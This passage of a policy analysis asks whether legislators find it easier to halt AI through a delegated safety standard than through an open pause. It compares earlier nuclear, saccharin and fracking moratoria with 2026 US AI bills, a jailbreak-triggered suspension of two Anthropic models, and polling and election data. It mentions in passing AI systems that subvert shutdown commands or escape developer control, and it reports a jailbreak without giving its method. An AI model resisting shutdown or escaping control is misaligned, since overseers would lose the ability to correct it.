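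Ministers lifted the halt and reimposed it within five weeks, though the geological evidence had not changed. Labour won the 2024 election after promising to ban fracking permanently, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, said the government would put the ban into law. A future government would then have to win a vote in Parliament before allowing fracking again.

### Fracking in New York

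New York's halt to fracking began as a delay. In July 2008, Governor David Paterson told the state's environmental department to study the effects of high-volume fracking, which uses very large amounts of water, before issuing permits. Under state law, the department could not approve wells of this kind until it finished an environmental review. By default, drilling companies had to wait, even though nobody had announced a ban.

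Legislators soon showed they would vote openly for a pause. In 2010 the state Senate voted 48 to 9, and the Assembly 93 to 43, to suspend new permits until the following May. Paterson vetoed the bill, which also covered some conventional wells, and ordered a narrower suspension himself.

These votes count against the idea that legislators always avoid voting explicitly for a halt. But they were fairly safe, because the pause would have lasted only a few months and the review was already holding up high-volume fracking. Most New Yorkers also did not live above the gas, though landowners in the south of the state who hoped to lease their land to gas companies stood to lose a lot.

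After Andrew Cuomo became governor in January 2011, his environmental department published a revised draft that would have allowed fracking in parts of the state under strict rules. In 2012, after receiving tens of thousands of public comments, the department asked the state health commissioner to review the health risks. The review took two more years, so the decision came after Cuomo's re-election in November 2014.

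On 17 December 2014, the acting health commissioner, Howard Zucker, told a televised cabinet meeting that there wasn't enough evidence that fracking was safe and that he would not want his own family to live near it. The environmental commissioner said he would prohibit fracking. Cuomo said he was deferring to the experts and played down his own role in the decision.

Both commissioners worked for Cuomo, and the risks they had to judge were uncertain enough that they could plausibly have allowed some drilling. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility, this should have shifted much of the blame to the commissioners. But the people who cared most still focused on the governor. The gas industry's lobbyists accused Cuomo of political gamesmanship, while environmental groups thanked him. Deferring to Zucker may have worked better with voters who followed the issue less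 closely, but we can't tell from the reactions of organised groups.

The ban became official in June 2015, when the environmental department completed the review it had started seven years earlier. Low gas prices and local bans had already made drilling in the state less attractive. In April 2020, legislators put the ban into law through the state budget, which let them support it without a separate vote. In 2024 they passed a separate bill extending it to fracking with carbon dioxide, which a company had proposed as an alternative to water.

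### Who felt the loss?

The four cases compare as follows:

| Case | Who set the condition | Who triggered the stop | Who took the blame | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California nuclear power | Legislature, 1976 | State energy commission, 1978 | The commission, from angry legislators | 50 years so far | Still in force |
| Saccharin | Congress, 1958 | FDA, 1977 | Mainly the FDA | It never took effect | Congress suspended it after eight months |
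| Fracking in England | Ministers, 2012 | Ministers, 2019, after tremors above the limit | Ministers and the company | Since 2019, except for five weeks in 2022 | Became an open moratorium |
| Fracking in New York | Governor, under state review law, 2008 | The governor's commissioners, 2014–15 | The governor, from the industry | Since 2008 | Became an open ban in statute |

The conditions passed or stayed in force where few people felt the loss. California's stopped only new nuclear plants, so Californians kept their existing reactors. Fracking had barely started in England and New York, so few jobs or household budgets depended on it. Saccharin, by contrast, was already in millions of kitchens, and Congress acted within months to keep it on sale. The petrol rationing that the EPA proposed for Los Angeles under the Clean Air Act also failed, since it would have affected nearly everyone who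 drove.

The number of people affected is hard to separate from two other differences. People tend to resent losing something they have more than going without something they have never tried, and saccharin was the only one of the four technologies that consumers already used directly. The halted energy projects also had substitutes, since California could burn more gas, and England and New York could buy gas elsewhere. The contrast between cyclamate and saccharin suggests that substitutes matter even when consumers already use the product.

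A halt on training larger AI models would resemble the energy cases if it left today's models in use, because most customers would lose only an improvement they hadn't yet seen. If the halt also withdrew models that people used every day at work, it would be closer to the saccharin case, and legislators would hear from many people besides the companies' lobbyists.

Four cases can't establish how often any of this happens, especially since only California and saccharin involved a standard that a legislature wrote itself. The cases were also selected because a stop occurred or nearly did. The sample would miss a bill that died because the industry recognized what its safety test would do, and a condition that developers met without much trouble. It therefore makes technical conditions look more effective at stopping technologies than they probably are.

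None of these governments offered the same halt both as a technical standard and as an open ban. Proposition 15 came closest, but it would have closed working plants as well as barring new ones. Without a fairer comparison, we can't tell from the success of California's conditions how many votes delegation added.

The fracking cases suggest that a technical condition can make a later ban easier to support openly. In New York, legislators put the ban into statute five years after regulators had imposed it, when the state had no high-volume fracking industry to close. In England, ministers who had once promoted fracking later campaigned on having stopped it. A condition that keeps an industry small also limits how many people a ban would hurt, so legislators who would not vote for a ban at the start may find it much safer to vote for one a decade later.

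## Who would decide to stop AI under the bills before Congress?

In 2026, members of Congress introduced four bills that would either stop some AI work or let officials stop it, and the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft proposal. Most of these five proposals combine a rule that legislators would vote for by name with a judgment that someone else would make later, and none presents the choice between an open pause and a halt by standard as clearly as the invented example about models above size X.

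None of these bills had become law by mid-November 2026. Any still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Stopping first

The closest thing to a pure open pause is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 25 March. From the day it became law, nobody could build or upgrade an AI data centre, where AI models are trained and run. The ban would last until Congress passed further laws meeting a long list of conditions. Those laws would have to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, share AI companies' wealth with the public, and make sure that new data centres didn't raise anyone's electricity bill. They would also have to end the moratorium explicitly, so meeting all the other conditions wouldn't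 be enough to let building resume.

No agency has to make a finding for the stop to begin or end. A member who voted for this bill would be voting for the stop, and lifting it would take another act of Congress. But the bill stops the construction of data centres and not training, so a company could go on training larger models in the data centres it already had, at least until it ran out of computing power.

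Even this bill leaves some decisions to officials. It covers any site that a company uses to develop or run AI models "at scale", but doesn't define the phrase. It also orders the Secretary of Commerce to ban exports of chips and computers for large-scale AI to countries that lack comparable laws, and someone would have to judge which laws are comparable. Another of its conditions for ending the pause is that the federal government must review and approve AI products before their release. So this open pause could end only after Congress set up the kind of safety test that can produce a halt by standard.

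The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), last updated on 21 April, listed no cosponsors and no further action.

Sanders's second bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, divides the decision differently. Congress would start a pause on advanced AI development, and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would end it. Sanders introduced the bill on 23 September with Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. The pause would last until the department was running and had established "clear rules and model review processes", according to the sponsors' press release, reprinted by the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying advanced systems, according to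 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times.

The pause would therefore end once rules exist, even if no one has found a model safe. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a secretary who would write lenient rules quickly, while one who liked it could let the department take years. Development would stay stopped if the department did nothing or Congress never funded it. A cabinet department also gives supporters of the pause little protection from the next president, who could dismiss its head at any time.

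The bill would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, and the scope of that ban would depend heavily on who interpreted it. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar include any system that can match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release instead describes AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that some existing models already match people across a broad range of tasks, but it would be much harder to argue that they exceed people in most domains. Legislators would vote for the ban, but the department enforcing it could decide which companies it applied to. The penalties include up to 20 years in prison for individuals and what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" for firms.

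The sponsors seem to have shifted one decision from Congress to the department while preparing the bill. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, lists systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those the law would ban. According to the summary of the bill as introduced, the department would supervise the removal of such capabilities. Both documents are summaries, so the difference may be only in wording.

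Sanders and Casar are clearly claiming credit for trying to stop something. They put the word "ban" in their bill's title, and Sanders said in the press release that a country racing towards a cliff should hit the brakes. But this is weak evidence of how their colleagues would vote, because a bill's sponsors are the members least likely to fear blame for it.

### Leaving the stop to officials and judges

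The American AI Security Act would briefly hold back each new model while the National Security Agency (NSA), a US intelligence agency, examined it. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 18 September and introduced it on 10 November with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. The Commerce Department would write rules on which models the law covered. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before releasing it or deploying it after a substantial modification. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

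The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. If the NSA recommended a safeguard that nobody knew how to build, the result would be a halt by standard. This would stop only deployment, and the developer could continue training.

The model would stay off the market for the first month or two, but if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release it anyway. NSA officials who wanted to stop a model would have to act promptly and put their objections on record. Officials who were short of staff, or who didn't want to be blamed for a refusal, could let it through by doing nothing.

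Gottheimer told reporters that his bill "isn't about stopping AI", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. He may expect developers to pass the safety checks. But a legislator who expected them to fail would also have reason to say this, to keep opponents from calling the bill a ban.

An older bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make deployment conditional on cooperation. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. Senate in September 2025 to create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. According to the text on Congress.wiki, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without meeting the bill's obligations for developers, which include providing detailed information about the system's training. Violators would pay at least $1 million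 a day. A developer that cooperated fully would apparently satisfy this condition whatever the evaluators thought of its model.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, AI work would continue unless the Secretary of Commerce ordered a stop. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July. They had already published its contents as one part of a longer draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

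Section 8 would let the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to be of a certain kind, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. "Imminent" means present or impending. A suspension would work like this:

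1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, where the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must rule on the request within 30 days of receiving it.
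3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the stop, the Secretary has to issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and the main reasons.
4. The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at the time.

The Secretary must lift an order early if the developer meets the criteria stated in it, or if the danger is no longer imminent. This makes it difficult to halt a model indefinitely by demanding a safeguard that nobody could build, because the Secretary would still have to lift the order once the model no longer presented an imminent danger. Orders also lapse, so keeping a model stopped would take a new decision every three months.

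Even with the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, the Secretary, whom the president appoints, would have to judge how likely an accident is when nothing like it has ever happened. The Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but could overrule the Under Secretary. If the department had published methods for assessing such risks, officials would have to apply them before a final order, but Section 8 doesn't stop the Secretary from acting if none exist.

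The largest developers would also have to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. In ordinary assessments, auditors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Like the word "safe" in a drinking water law, this test requires a judgment about how much harm is acceptable, and Congress would leave that judgment to private firms and the official who licenses them. A poor assessment alone wouldn't be enough for an emergency order, because the danger would also have to be imminent.

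Congress would keep some control over which companies the law affects. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation, which would exempt smaller developers, but the bill gives her no power to lower it to cover more of them.

Anthropic's draft would move the final decision to a court. Politico revealed the draft on 16 October, and CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises Politico's report. The Commerce Department could not stop a model itself but would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so, and no other agency could order a suspension. The threshold, which closely resembles the FRONTIER Act's, is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing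 or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also override some state laws on AI safety.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop a model at once, and a court could later overturn a final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Anthropic's draft would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an interest in making its models harder to suspend, though a spokesperson said the draft reflected policy proposals the company had published earlier in the year.

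A judge might also be unusually well suited to take the blame, because federal judges serve for life and don't face election. Fiorina expected legislators to keep most of the blame when courts enforce a specific statute, but he was thinking of laws that settle in advance who gains and who loses. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would have to decide whether a danger was imminent, so voters could more easily see the stop as the judge's choice.

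### The five proposals compared

The table starts with the proposal that leaves the most to Congress and ends with the one that puts a judge in charge:

| Proposal | Who imposes the stop | On what finding | For how long | Who lifts it | Default if the agency does nothing | Sponsors and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) | Congress | None | Until Congress passes the laws it lists | Congress | Building stays stopped | Sanders; introduced 25 March 2026, referred to Senate Commerce Committee |
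| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress | None for the pause | Until a new department has rules and model reviews; the ban on superintelligence is permanent | The department lifts the pause | Development stays stopped | Sanders and Casar; introduced 23 September 2026 |
| American AI Security Act | Congress holds each new model for review; the NSA can extend the stop through its recommendations | Serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological danger | 30 to 60 days, or until the developer carries out the recommendations | The NSA, the developer by complying, or the passing of the deadline | Release may go ahead after the deadline | Gottheimer and Lawler; introduced 10 November 2026, referred to two House committees |
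| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of up to 90 | The Secretary, a court, or the order's expiry | Work continues, and existing orders lapse | Obernolte and Trahan; introduced 23 July 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Not reported | Not reported | Work continues | No known sponsor; in circulation by October 2026 |

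The proposals range from Congress ordering a stop itself to leaving the decision to an official or a judge, and the effect of inaction changes with the decision-maker. An open-ended stop imposed by Congress stays in place if no one acts, but when an official or a judge decides, inaction lets the work go ahead, either immediately or after a deadline. No proposal in the table matches the invented ban on training a model above size X unless an agency finds it safe. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would come nearest once its approval system had replaced its pause, but its sponsors would first have to win votes for an open-ended pause.

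This makes the bills a poor natural experiment. If the FRONTIER Act passed and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act failed, delegation might be the reason, but it might also be that the FRONTIER Act would not stop anything immediately.

More proposals may follow. Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Thune is the Republican majority leader, and Klobuchar is a Democrat.

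### How the government suspended two models in June 2026

Before members introduced most of these bills, and without a new statute, the federal government had forced a company to withdraw two AI models. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asked developers to let the government examine their models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other partners. The arrangement was voluntary, and MeriTalk reports that the order expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

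Ten days later, the administration used its power over exports instead. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the dispute started. Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak of Anthropic's model Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, usually by wording a request in a particular way. Senior officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, arguing that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify removing the models for everyone.

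The administration then imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic said it couldn't identify foreign users, or its own foreign employees, quickly enough to block only them, so it withdrew the models from the public everywhere. The export controls thus led to a general suspension, partly because of the company's technical limits.

The legal basis was unclear enough that four House members from both parties wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to ask what it was. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) identifies the instrument as an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The source is a brief news article, not a legal analysis, but its explanation fits the other accounts. If that explanation is correct, the department relied on powers Congress delegated years earlier,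 mainly with goods and technical data in mind.

It is also hard for an outsider to tell who was responsible for the decision, because at least two cabinet secretaries and the White House were involved. Bessent had led the administration's response to Mythos, other senior officials pressed Anthropic to withdraw the models, and Lutnick's department imposed and later lifted the controls.

For a short time, the halt depended on a standard. Lau and colleagues report that White House officials told WIRED they would allow the models back only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its most advanced models. Security experts said such a guarantee might be impossible. No statute contained the condition, and no agency had published it as a rule for comment.

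The government then accepted much less. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely. Anthropic said it had blocked the jailbreak that started the dispute and was working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate jailbreaks by severity. Lutnick warned that his department could reconsider if the company broke its commitments. According to Anthropic, as reported in The News International, access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July.

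So the lifting condition changed from a guarantee that experts thought might be impossible to a repair of one known fault. A published standard would at least have let outsiders see whether Anthropic had met it or officials had lowered it. Much of what the public knows about the reasons comes from Anthropic and from officials speaking to reporters. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's 2025 AI plan, said the administration's approval requirements "change constantly" and stay secret even from the administration itself. He was about to join OpenAI, which had its own reasons to complain.

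Most of the criticism targeted the executive branch. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada, sued the federal government, claiming the restrictions threatened its existence. Trahan accused the administration of choosing company by company who could use the newest models, with "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out." CNA later wrote that "Washington" had forced the suspension. None of these critics appears to have blamed Congress for giving officials such broad powers over exports.

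The theory of delegation predicts this pattern, but Congress can't have passed its export laws to avoid blame for suspending Fable 5, which didn't exist yet. Legislators can evidently escape blame for a delegated decision without planning to. These reactions come from politicians, journalists and a company with money at stake, so they don't show whom ordinary voters held responsible.

According to Lau and colleagues, some legislators saw the suspension as a reason for Congress to reclaim authority over AI. Trahan said it showed that Congress needed to set lasting standards. The bill she introduced with Obernolte a few weeks later would provide the legal procedure that she said was missing, but an appointee, the Secretary of Commerce, would still decide whether a model should stop.

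At the end of June, the White House got a similar result from OpenAI by asking. OpenAI had not planned to restrict its new GPT-5.6 models but agreed to release them at first only to a small group of organisations vetted by the White House. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a leaked memo that this was not the company's preferred way to release a model.

### What the bills would have changed in June

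The FRONTIER Act would have made the Secretary of Commerce clearly responsible for suspending Anthropic's models on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Section 8 of the bill would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on those grounds. The Secretary would have had to explain why the jailbreak put more than 50 people in imminent danger or threatened more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing, and congressional committees would have received the order within three days.

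The public might not have learned much more, however. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. The June controls lasted 18 days, well within the 45-day limit for a provisional order. Courts also couldn't have reviewed the order during that time, except on constitutional grounds.

The administration might also have avoided section 8, because the bill limits only actions that rest wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could have said they were restricting exports for some other national security reason and argued that the section didn't apply. A court would then have had to decide what their real reason was.

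Anthropic's draft would have required the Commerce Department to take its evidence to a judge before suspending the models. The draft would also have barred other federal agencies and officers from halting a model on their own, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have examined Fable 5 before its release and might have found the jailbreak. The data centre moratorium would have made no direct difference, because Anthropic had already trained both models.

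## Is a halt easier to enact as a standard than as an open pause?

In the simple model of credit and blame, the answer depends on the ratio of blame to credit that legislators would expect from an open vote for a halt. With the model's invented figures, legislators vote openly when the ratio is below about 0.57 and prefer to delegate when it is higher; a halt that would fail in an open vote would pass through delegation only when the ratio is between 1 and 2. Nobody has measured this ratio for AI, but polls, the November 2026 elections and support for existing bills allow a rough guess.

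### Who would feel a halt?

Developers would lose the most from a halt, and they would know exactly why. Their investors would lose too, including anyone whose pension fund holds technology shares. Data centre construction drives much of the growth in the US economy, according to *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, an Associated Press story published by KSL. The story also reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq share index fell to 11 per cent below its peak in the week of the election. Investors were worried that higher borrowing costs would slow construction, and a halt to training would probably worry them more.

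Many workers might welcome a halt. In March 2026, 7 in 10 Americans thought AI would cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But in a September survey for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder, though they tended to expect fewer jobs overall.

Users would lose little if a halt left today's models running, and they don't seem to side with the industry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found in June and July that 63 per cent of heavy users and 71 per cent of non-users thought the government did too little to regulate AI.

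In September, 64 per cent of Americans told the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research that AI was developing too fast, while 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. About 8 in 10 Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

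The likely losers from a halt are few and organised, while the likely winners are many and scattered. Fiorina expected legislators to prefer precise statutes in such cases, but his argument applies only if the winners would notice the vote and reward legislators for it.

### What people say about a pause, a ban and a test

Poll answers depend heavily on the question. In the summer of 2025, 1,509 adults were surveyed about "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", to last until stronger regulations were in place. They were told that some experts had proposed the idea. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67 per cent were in favour, 16 per cent opposed and 17 per cent not sure.

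The question did not mention any benefits people might give up, but a September 2026 poll by Public First for Politico did. Respondents chose between pausing, because AI is already good enough and more powerful systems bring risks, and continuing, because more powerful systems could bring significant benefits. In each of six countries, including the United States, between 45 and 51 per cent chose the pause and between 31 and 40 per cent chose to continue. Among Americans who had voted for Trump in 2024, the pause led by only 44 to 40 per cent, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian-language summary.

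In another September poll, Data for Progress described to likely voters the Sanders and Casar bill, which combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it. Among Republicans, 63 per cent supported it. The question combined the two measures, so the results don't show whether respondents supported the pause, the ban or both.

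A permanent stop to all AI is far less popular. CBS News found that very few people wanted one. Most thought the United States had to develop AI, and faster than China, but wanted development to slow down.

Somewhat more people support safety testing than a pause when asked about each separately. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that 64 per cent of adults supported an "immediate pause" until developers had proved the technology safe. In the same survey, 73 per cent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development, and the institute reports that about as many wanted AI regulated like medicines, with extensive testing before deployment. If the same people answered both questions, at least 37 per cent supported both the pause and slow development, so many respondents evidently don't see the two as conflicting.

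The gap widens when people have to choose between approaches. The AI Policy Institute (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters that choice in June, and most supported measures for safe deployment over an outright ban or no regulation.

Voters who support safety testing may not support a halt if every system fails. Demand Progress, an advocacy group, cites a poll in which 79 per cent of voters wanted companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Taken literally, these voters want a halt if no company can supply the proof. But many of them probably assume that a competent company could. A pollster could check by telling half the respondents that experts expect every company to fail. None of these polls tested this, and none presented the same halt both as a pause and as a safety test.

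### Where the estimates fall in the model

Polls can give a crude value for the ratio. Suppose each supporter of a halt gives a legislator one unit of credit for an open vote, and each opponent gives one unit of blame. To allow for negativity bias, suppose instead that each opponent counts double. The doubling is arbitrary, but it shows how much the answer depends on it:

| Poll | For | Against | Blame ÷ credit | Best option | Ratio if opponents count double | Best option |
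|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, all adults | 67% | 16% | 0.24 | Open vote | 0.48 | Open vote |
| Data for Progress, likely voters | 68% | 25% | 0.37 | Open vote | 0.74 | Delegation, though an open vote beats doing nothing |
| Public First, Trump voters | 44% | 40% | 0.91 | Delegation, though an open vote beats doing nothing | 1.82 | Delegation only |

On these numbers, a legislator with an average electorate doesn't need to avoid blame and should be willing to vote for the pause by name. But if opponents count double, a Republican who depends on Trump voters will vote for a halt only if the bill delegates the decision to an agency. A standard could therefore still be easier to pass, because a bill usually needs some of those Republicans.

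How much easier a standard is to enact depends on the shares of credit and blame that a legislator keeps after delegating. With the shares from the online 20-point game, 66 per cent of the credit and 51 per cent of the blame, delegation changes the legislator's vote only when the ratio of blame to credit is between 1 and about 1.3. The Republican in the table would vote against both bills. With the adjusted shares, which leave out ordinary gifts, there is no such range.

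The calculation also treats everyone's opinion as equally strong. A voter who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may never think about it again, whereas an AI company might spend millions to defeat a legislator. Until November 2026, legislators had little evidence of whether voters' opinions or company spending would matter more.

### The November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Data centres were among the main subjects of the campaign. KSL reports that campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements mentioning them, with Democrats outspending Republicans by more than three to one. Campaigns don't usually spend this much on a subject they expect to bring them only blame.

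In NBC's exit poll, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the combined 56 per cent covers AI as well as data centres. In the AP Voter Poll, about a quarter of voters also chose "crucial", but the Associated Press concluded that the issue was not particularly motivating, because far more voters said the same about corruption or the cost of living. Both polls suggest that the issue could move some votes in a close race but decided few votes on its own.

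Voters also decided on data centre restrictions directly, in local referendums. The firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 of these, and restrictions won in 44 of the 45 with complete counts, according to KSL. Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026) gives a slightly different count, 40 out of 41, and reports that Ohio voters passed outright bans in 11 municipalities and milder rules in another seven. Since nearly all the measures passed, calling one a ban doesn't seem to have hurt it much.

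These results are weaker evidence about Congress than they look. Only about 266,000 people voted on the local measures, according to Slade, Stockton and colleagues in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, and they lived in places where somebody had already organised against data centres. They also voted by secret ballot, so nobody could hold them responsible. Truthout reports that over 500 local jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans before the election. Those approvals are a better test of the theory of blame avoidance, because local officials presumably cast most of the votes openly, in front of angry residents and the companies concerned.

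But when a town bans a data centre, the centre goes somewhere else, and the town keeps its access to AI and loses mainly some tax revenue. A national halt would bring greater losses, and would not remove the noise or water use of any centre already running. The election is therefore better evidence of whether voters want a large building next door than of whether they want companies to stop training models. Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress support this. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats had similar average scores on AI safety and differed clearly only on data centres.

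Some opposition does extend to the models. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a poll, taken shortly before the election, in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. A few candidates also targeted model development as well as data centers. William Lawrence, a Democrat in Michigan, called for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction" and won his House seat.

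Slade and colleagues, who write for the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who ran on a federal moratorium on data centres, 17 of whom took seats from Republicans. They don't say how many candidates lost with the same promise, so we can't calculate a success rate. But by their count, at least 47 members, or about 9 per cent of Congress, have already accepted whatever blame an open pause on data centres might bring.

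Politicians who changed their minds during the campaign may be better evidence than those who started out opposed. David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, at first rejected a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent, and won. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the "epicenter of AI development" before announcing that it would stop issuing permits for new data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said the pause existed "in name only", and an advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some permits. Abbott lost. Many other things went wrong for Republicans that year, but rivals could clearly attack a halt for being too weak.

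In a memo about Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee called data centres "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". It warned that if he lost and data centres got the blame, politicians elsewhere would "not go near the next one." He lost. Legislators who draw the memo's conclusion will fear being on the industry's side, so doing nothing becomes politically risky for them. In the model, this makes both an open pause and a standard easier to pass.

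Newsweek also reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day had records favouring faster adoption of AI. Those records may not explain the losses, since most Republicans who kept their seats may have had similar ones, and voters had other reasons to turn against the party, including the cost of living and disapproval of Trump.

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that political groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Senator Darlene Graham of South Carolina received $4.5 million in AI industry money and lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". One election in a bad year for Republicans can't show that such spending never works, but it gives legislators a reason to expect less blame for halting AI than they might have feared.

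Politicians who act on AI also seem able to win credit for it. Before the election, about 4 in 10 Americans told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI. Afterwards, the campaign group Climate Power said its own exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground areas (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). Climate Power campaigned on the issue, so it has an interest in that finding.

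### Who supports which bill?

Most legislators have preferred milder bills to a pause, though we might expect a rush to sponsor one if they believed the polls and wanted credit. By mid-November, the FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act also had some support, including from Representative Ro Khanna, who planned his own bill against models that can improve themselves. But in early December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) listed the leading proposals as safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and transparency, and discussed a pause only as the aim of Sanders and some advocacy groups.

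Many backers of the milder bills don't want a halt in any form, which weakens this as evidence that a halt is easier to enact as a standard. In September, OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for outsiders to assess developers' work, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI presumably expects to pass the audits. The bill would also override state laws on AI development for three years, which a company might want enough to accept the audits.

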